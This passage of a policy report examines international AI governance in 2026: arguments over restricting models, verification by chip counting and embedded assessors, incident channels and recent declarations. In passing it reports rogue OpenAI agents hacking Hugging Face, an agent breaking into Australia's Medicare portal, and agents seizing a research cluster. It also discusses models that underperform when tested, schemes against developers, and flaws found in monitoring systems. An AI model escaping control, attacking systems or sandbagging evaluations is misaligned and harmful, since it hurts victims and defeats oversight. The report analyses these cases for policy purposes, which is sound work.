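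Sacks concluded that American companies had no reason to restrict tasks that Chinese models would do anyway, according to ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026). The Hugging Face case partly supports him. The restrictions failed Hugging Face, a legitimate user, in an emergency and led the American company to turn to a Chinese competitor. Meanwhile, OpenAI had switched off many of its own safeguards for the agents that were attacking. The United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models too, which might have left Hugging Face without a good substitute.

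However, the case is weak evidence against regulation, because the companies had adopted these restrictions voluntarily. It also doesn't show how many criminals the same safeguards had stopped. Attackers have tricked models into helping them by pretending to do defensive work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, so removing the safeguards would help attackers too. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures. Delangue also has a commercial interest in open models, since his company runs a platform for sharing them.

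A better remedy is to identify trustworthy defenders in advance. OpenAI has a programme that gives such users fewer restrictions, but it announced that Hugging Face had joined on 21 July, eight days after the last of the agents had gone. If countries agreed to restrict hacking abilities in all models, including Chinese ones, they would need to approve defenders before an attack and include small organisations in countries without a frontier developer.

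### Too much power in one place

A government that can block dangerous models might also block models whose answers it dislikes. David Sacks predicts that an American agency with power over model releases would press companies to suppress what officials call misinformation, leading to "a surveillance and censorship state" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026).

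*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that early controls could lead to broader ones. A government that wants to keep dangerous abilities from spreading might begin by testing models before release. If similar models appeared elsewhere, it would have to restrict open-weight models and then decide who could use the closed ones. It might eventually limit what researchers could publish. According to the essay, supporters of such controls should state in advance how far they would go.

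A global authority would raise the same problem and be less accountable, because people cannot vote it out. Authoritarian governments would presumably want a say in its decisions, and could try to classify political criticism as a harm that models must prevent. Human rights groups similarly feared that governments would use the UN Convention against Cybercrime to pursue dissidents abroad. Inspectors could also pass valuable secrets to their own governments.

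But leaving AI unregulated also concentrates power, because a few executives, including Altman, now decide who can use the most powerful models and for what. Altman told the Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use those models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026).

Governments can also intervene without a dedicated law. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos, although it had no specific authority to block a model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models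 for almost three weeks.

A law could make such decisions less arbitrary by requiring officials to give reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. A post written on Anthropic's behalf and archived by The Code compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. That comparison is convincing only where courts are independent, and a global authority would also operate in places where they are not.

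The danger also depends on what powers the authority has. A body that approves every frontier model would be very powerful, whereas one that only receives incident reports could not stop anyone from publishing. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would be hard to use for censorship if it defined a biological weapon precisely.

### Losing the lead

Slowing down could let a less careful country take the lead. Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei, who shares part of this concern, calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

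His own plan would shorten the American lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises his estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore use up about a sixth to a half of that lead. If every generation of models were delayed by the full waiting period and China did not slow down, the lead would be gone after two to six generations.

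The loss would probably be smaller than that. The wait would stop a new model from helping develop its successor, but the company's researchers could keep working with older models. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower progress in the United States could slow them too. At least two of them, Z.ai and Moonshot, have also taken steps to limit the hacking risk from their models.

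Amodei proposes slowing China too. He would block sales of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, and make it harder to steal models or train new ones on their answers. These measures could give American companies more time to be careful. But they could also make an agreement with China harder to reach, because its leaders might see a request for joint restraint as part of the same effort to hold their country back.

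The risk of losing a lead to a rival country is a strong objection to a long pause by one country alone. It is not a reason to avoid better security, since protecting a model from theft also protects the lead. The objection would also be much weaker against an agreement that slowed both countries equally, if each could tell whether the other was complying.

### Resilience

Some critics of restrictions want governments to act early in other ways. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call on them to prioritise resilience, which the American research organisation RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

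Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important, though their position is often mistaken for the opposite. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they called AI a "normal" technology and gave electricity and the internet as other examples. Kapoor and colleagues now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They disagree with two other groups. The first, which includes many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, thinks that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles that slow other technologies, so those critics concentrate on slowing AI down. The second recognizes how much laws, professions and habits limit AI's effects but wants to keep those institutions as they are.

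Kapoor and colleagues take seriously one of the more alarming forecasts, that AI could automate the development of better AI, and have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers think AI is improving much faster at tasks whose results are easy to check, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

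The case for resilience is strongest if restrictions would delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, a material that is hard to make and can be monitored. Even so, preventing their spread has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. The essay argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that competitors can match the best models within months. In that case, governments should spend those months preparing. They could, for example, fund more developers at the understaffed foundation that maintains PHP. Without requiring a treaty, that would help protect against attackers whether they use American models, Chinese models or no AI.

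Resilience has weaknesses as a policy. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that more than 50 experts could not fully agree on a definition. Some took it to mean restoring damaged systems, others showing regulators that a company controls its agents. A government could spend a great deal on resilience without being able to tell whether the country was safer. Resilience is also a poor answer to an irreversible loss of control, although better monitoring and isolation could make one less likely.

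Most governments can combine resilience with some restrictions. The essay accepts that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Britain's foreign secretary asked for testing, transparency and resilience in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Resilience and restriction conflict most over open-weight models. Supporters of resilience want defenders to have powerful models they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did, but attackers can download the same models.

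## What agreements are proposed, and could they be checked?

Proposals made in 2026 range from exchanging warnings about AI accidents to stopping companies from building more capable models. Two governments could start exchanging warnings within months, and victims would expose some of the incidents that either side tried to hide. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether a limit on development is being followed, especially in a country that wants to break it.

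### What the proposals would require

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the tightest deadline. In September 2025, scientists and political figures asked governments to agree on red lines, meaning limits that no AI developer may cross, and to have strong enforcement in place by the end of 2026, which was 26 days away on 5 December. The appeal names dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment but does not define the lines, and whether anyone could check them would depend on their wording. Experts can test, at least roughly, whether a model gives a beginner working instructions for a nerve agent, but they have no test that shows whether a model will always stay under human control.

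In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a more modest request called *Pacing the Frontier*. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its main sentence, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), such tools are meant to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Without them, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone.

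Amodei thinks slowing down makes sense now but did not in 2023, when others first called for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

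Amodei is less hopeful about foreign governments, and called a global agreement on the pace of development "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), deals mainly with American law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess a powerful model's risks before training it or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

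Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that company heads asked the UN Security Council for lighter measures, mainly common testing standards and incident reporting. None of these would limit how capable a model could become.

The coalition that met in New York two days later wanted inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, El Cronista reported. Chatham House, a British research institute for international affairs, distinguishes circuit breakers from kill switches. A circuit breaker blocks a particular dangerous output, such as the solution to a problem that had held up a weapons maker. A kill switch stops or pauses the whole system. Either works only if someone notices the danger in time, as OpenAI failed to do in July.

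Others want governments to control development directly. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to require licences before companies develop or release a model, and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In *Statement* (2026), he also asked for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. It acknowledges drawbacks, including giving up America's lead, burdening industry and leaking sensitive information during verification, but argues that racing would be more dangerous.

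Chatham House instead wants governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready for a crisis, when leaders will have little time to negotiate.

| Proposal | Who would act | By when | What others would need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | All governments | End of 2026 | Whether anyone crosses the agreed lines |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government, with others | No date | Nothing yet, because it covers only tools |
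| Amodei's essays | Companies, then democracies, then authoritarian states | No date | Safety practices, then the speed of development |
| Company heads at the UN | Governments and companies | No date | Whether companies test models and report incidents |
| The New York coalition | Governments and companies | Soon | Whether inspectors get access and shutdown works |
| Aguirre | Every government | Immediately | Whether anyone develops a model without a licence |
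| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A US–China coalition | No date | The size of training runs and the location of chips |
| Chatham House | Governments and international bodies | Before a crisis | Nothing until an agreement takes effect |

### Counting chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could therefore check an agreement by counting chips. Chipmakers would report every sale, and owners would declare where they keep their chips. Inspectors would visit some declared sites and compare serial numbers with the sales records. Analysts would search satellite images and electricity records for undeclared sites.

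How well this works depends on the size of the training run. The table assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Those figures are about right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

| Operations in the training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
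| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A site that draws 450 megawatts uses as much electricity as several hundred thousand American homes and is very hard to hide, but one that draws 4.5 megawatts could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Detection also gets harder as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a run that takes 450 megawatts today would take about 17 megawatts in three years.

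Counting chips does not show what they are used for. A data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night while looking the same from outside. Inspectors would also miss smuggled chips and any that a country made secretly for itself. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei phones. It argues that nuclear arms control is a good template for AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor."

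That is true of a finished model, which fits on a few disks, but less true of the largest training runs, which need buildings almost as easy to spot as a nuclear reactor. Researchers already find and measure big data centres using satellite images and building permits. But no international body keeps a register of AI chips, and Chatham House says chips that report their own location and use do not yet exist at scale.

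### Reports, tests and whistleblowers

A second method is to make developers declare their large training runs. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with the chip register. If a company declared a run on 30,000 chips but its site used enough electricity for 100,000, inspectors would ask what the other 70,000 were doing.

Parts of this method already exist. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The United States required similar notice for larger training runs from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

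Inspectors who rely on a developer's declarations can miss whatever it leaves out. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, but failed to discover that it was also working on a bomb. Companies can also write truthful reports that aren't useful. thezvi doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law but follows another.

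Outside testers can find dangerous abilities that a developer missed or played down. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test models, mostly with the companies' consent. But testers can only examine what they receive, so a treaty inspector would need to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all of a model's parameters, could confirm this without revealing them. A company could still make the same model more dangerous by giving it better tools.

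A model may also deliberately perform worse when it detects a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so an inspector may have to assess a checking system that the company's own staff struggle to understand. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. Experts from rival countries therefore agree on much of the research needed to verify an agreement, although their governments have not made one.

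Whistleblowers can reveal what none of these methods would find. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

But that was 17 years after the treaty, and nobody can count on a defector. Employees may also be afraid to speak. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). California has since given some legal protection to AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but an engineer on a secret government project, in the United States or China,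 would still risk prison for doing so.

### Assessors inside the companies

Inspectors who work inside a company can see things that outside testers cannot, such as a model's behaviour during training or an argument between engineers about whether to stop. This is the newest of the five methods, and companies began to allow it in late 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders therefore study the evidence privately and publish their conclusions. Inspectors under a treaty would need a similar arrangement.

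On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic fears that evaluators could take the designs to other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six may not share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other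 projects.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, although Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
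- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, though it will also publish findings.

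Apollo's terms show how much a company can hold back even from assessors it has invited. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

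Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its information about the restrictions comes from OpenAI and the assessors.

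Even limited access has helped outside researchers find several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove material without readers knowing. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not checked the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

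Another problem is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic's announcement of the arrangement also said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

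Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and set the terms, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. The arrangement is also voluntary.

An international agreement would also need inspectors whom both governments accept. China is unlikely to accept the findings of an American nonprofit that an American company selected, and the United States would not accept a Chinese equivalent. Each would want its own inspectors or an international body, which would give the companies much more reason to fear for their secrets. The work by METR and the others is therefore mainly a test of inspection methods. It can show what an inspector needs to see and how to hide the rest, but not whether rival governments would let each other inspect their companies.

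### Incident notification as a test case

An agreement to exchange incident reports is the easiest to make, and the United States and China have apparently agreed to open a channel for this. But governments can only share what they know, and Lee and Hedlin argued in October, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that companies in neither country supply the information such a channel would need.

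No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, though some states have reporting laws. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to find and fix safety problems, but they did not pledge to report them to a regulator by any deadline. A federal task force is designing ways to report incidents, but it has no power to enforce them.

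Lee and Hedlin also compare testing budgets. CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the main US testing agency, has $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one. If CAISSI tested every American model, it could spend about $250,000 on each. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the 59 were not frontier models and the British institute mostly tests foreign models. Still, the US agency has about a sixth of the British institute's budget, even though most of the leading companies are American and hardly any are British.

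China's internet regulator already requires safety tests and safeguards against loss of control, and the Chinese government can give companies orders more easily than the US government can. But responsibility is spread across several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or records.

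A warning has to pass through four stages. The company must notice the incident and report it to its own government, which must then recognise that it is serious and decide to tell the other government. A hotline between the two governments improves only the last stage. If each stage works 80 per cent of the time, only 41 per cent of incidents are passed on. If companies notice only half of their incidents, the share falls to 26 per cent.

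A reporting deadline would not have helped Hugging Face during the July 2026 attack, because OpenAI did not know about it. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's email to the Australian government. A 15-day deadline might have shortened that delay, depending on when OpenAI found the breach in its records. A channel limited to the United States and China might not have carried either warning, since neither victim was Chinese.

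Governments would also have to decide which incidents to report. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. American officials would not want to tell Beijing about all 80, because details of some might reveal how a new model works. But if they reported only attacks on Chinese organisations, Chinese developers would learn little about how to prevent their own accidents.

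Lee and Hedlin would start with domestic reforms that the United States and China could each make without the other's consent. In the United States, they want binding tests for frontier models, with auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or government agency. They think China should bring its authority and expertise together. For open-weight models, they point to a scheme from the Chinese company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It labels models green if they are safe to release, yellow if they need gradual or restricted release, and red if release must wait for a review.

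### Why limits are harder to check than reports

Outsiders often discover an incident before those responsible disclose it. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. A government that hides a serious incident therefore risks embarrassment if the victim reveals it. But this check fails when an incident stays inside a company, as when OpenAI's agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters.

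A forbidden training run has no victim to report it, so inspectors have to find it themselves in time. Suppose a secret run lasts 90 days and leaves no trace afterwards. One surprise inspection a year, at a random time, has a 25 per cent chance of falling within those 90 days. With four inspections, the chance that at least one does is 68 per cent, and with twelve it is about 97 per cent. Even then, the inspectors must be at the right building and recognise what the chips are doing.

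Missed cases can also do more harm under a limit on development than under a notification channel. Both countries are better off with a channel that catches two-thirds of incidents than with none, but if checks on a limit catch two-thirds of violations, a country that keeps its promise may find that its rival has built a much more powerful model. Those checks would also require each side to show the other its most valuable secrets, while an incident report can leave most of them out.

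Some violations would also be hard to define. A cap on the size of training runs gives inspectors a number to check, but a halt to recursive self-improvement does not, because AI already writes code for the people who develop the next model. A treaty would have to specify how much of that work is allowed. Assessors embedded in AI companies could judge this far better than satellites could, but only in companies that let them in.

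An agreement would also need to cover many companies. Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's position describes a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify it. The analysis infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. Requiring the laboratories to stop together protects each company from falling behind, but it also lets any one of them block the pause.

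### How long agreements take

Earlier agreements suggest how long governments might need. The durations in the table are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different kinds of starting points.

| Agreement | Starting point | In operation or in force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months |
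| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | UN resolution, December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years |
| Convention on protecting nuclear material | First talks, October 1977 | February 1987 | 9 years |
| Kigali Amendment on HFCs, gases that warm the climate | First proposals, 2009 | January 2019 | 10 years |
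| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | First scientific warning, June 1974 | January 1989 | 14 years |

Governments set up the hotline and the accident notices in less than a year, both times after a frightening event. The agreements that restricted what countries could do, or set rules for guarding dangerous material, took eight years or more. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet covers March to September 2027. If he is right, governments have time to arrange notification but almost certainly not to negotiate a treaty on AI development from scratch. If the danger is ten years away, a treaty is possible, provided work starts soon.

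These negotiations were quick partly because of earlier preparation. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, so negotiators had a starting point after Chernobyl. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol lasted only nine months because scientists and diplomats had spent years on the subject and had already agreed on a framework treaty. Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment, for which the United States had led the drafting of a complete text years before other governments were ready to accept it.

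According to Chatham House, governments would have to settle the scope, main duties and compliance approach of a draft AI agreement in advance. It also says the text should come in separate parts, so that negotiators can use the ones that fit the crisis, and that the organisations carrying it out should rely where possible on enforcement methods they already have. Disputed questions, such as who pays and how far inspectors may intrude on a country's sovereignty, could wait until governments decide whether to bring the agreement into force.

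Chatham House accepts that drafting an agreement in advance does not create the political will to use it. The draft may also fit the wrong emergency, since officials who prepared for an AI-designed virus could face a swarm of AI agents instead. But without a draft, governments would probably have to improvise. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a hypothetical emergency meeting in which a president has to settle policy on self-improving AI, chip verification and China almost at once, without years to build an expert agency first.

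Some of the preparation is physical and cannot be rushed. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every chip sold from January onwards could report its location, half of all chips would still be untraceable after one year, and an eighth after three years. If governments waited for a crisis before requiring such chips, they would be unable to track the chips already in use during that crisis.

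Talks can also start before either side is ready to promise anything. Before the September meeting between the United States and China, the Center for American Progress, a Washington research organisation, urged the two countries to discuss moderating the speed of AI development, but said not to expect a treaty. The countries could then practise inspections on old models whose secrets are no longer worth much. This would show whether inspectors can tell a training run from ordinary use, and which company secrets an inspection reveals.

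## What have governments decided so far, and why?

None of the international decisions governments made about AI in autumn 2026 is legally binding. Groups of countries signed two declarations, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, and their leaders reached a spoken understanding about AI in war. The rules that companies must obey come from the European Union, China and a few American states. Governments acted mostly out of fear of cyberattacks and of losing control of AI systems, and job losses played almost no part in their decisions.

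### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, intentional or not. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks low enough. Nobody could enforce these promises, although California later passed a law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks.

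The early agreement did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the joint statement (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain also declined, because it found the text too vague on global governance and national security.

A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Speaking at a session on exporting American AI, he told other countries that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. American companies would presumably sell them much of that technology. The attack on Hugging Face came five months after his speech and did not change the American position.

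The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reports that Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the two chairs, called the Dialogue the first UN platform for discussing how to govern AI. Her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said developing countries feared falling too far behind to ever catch up. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs and cannot make rules.

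Governments did more in the following months, but little of it has legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or event | Who took part | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders | Nothing |
| 23 September | Security Council session on AI | The Council's 15 members | Nothing |
| 25 September | Incident channel and regular dialogue | United States and China | A political promise to talk |
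| 9 November | Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Political promises without penalties |
| Mid-November | Human involvement in military decisions | Trump and Xi | A spoken promise |

### Two declarations without Washington or Beijing

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) the day before world leaders began their speeches at the UN. It contains three requests:

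- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

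Twenty countries signed, the same number the Finnish presidency gave in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Many news reports said 22 countries, but that was the number of people who signed. They included both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, sets no capability thresholds and starts no testing scheme. A government could keep its promise to "explore" an institution by attending a meeting about it. The call also addresses its request for mandatory testing to companies, but only the governments that signed could require it, each in its own country.

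Støre said that warnings from people at AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories also cited AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and broken into real computers. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued most directly for joint action, writing that safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The text does not mention jobs or ask anyone to slow down.

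Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stubb would also prefer something similar within the UN, but he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take it up, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek account of Politico's interview. The comparison with the atomic agency is ambitious because the agency's inspectors rely on treaties and agreements that states have formally accepted.

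The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, so the signatories govern large markets but almost none of the companies that build the leading models.

Britain and France did sign a second text seven weeks later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Japan and Sierra Leone joined them, as did five countries that had backed the September call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

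The Paris text is more specific than the September call. Developers promised to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The promise therefore covers unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack. The signatories also recognised the importance of real-time monitoring, because without it a developer may not know that a model needs to be shut down.

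Other promises leave companies a lot of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that already restricts its evaluators can continue to do so. They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in countries without such standards. Governments and companies also agreed to improve existing reporting of incidents and to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on them would help.

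Governments also promised to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. A foreign victim of a stray AI agent has no clear remedy today. Such a law would fill that gap, but the declaration sets no deadline for passing one.

The text names both loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks as risks that common testing should cover. It mentions economic progress but not unemployment.

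### The Security Council session

The Security Council first discussed AI in 2023, when China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor people. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired another session in 2024, according to Arab News. The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

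France held the Council's presidency that month and had to explain why the Council should discuss AI. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. The Council is more familiar with misuse by people than with AI systems acting against their owners' instructions. The second danger became more concrete the same day, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal.

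The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, which makes it potentially the most powerful body to have discussed AI. It imposed none at its September session, which was a briefing where members give speeches but do not vote. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. Kratsios told the Council that there was no reason to pause the technology or constrain it with new global structures, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. A binding resolution on frontier models therefore has no realistic chance while that remains American policy.

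UN secretary-general António Guterres had asked for something less ambitious the day before. He wanted countries to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). States have not agreed to negotiate such a framework.

### What the United States and China agreed

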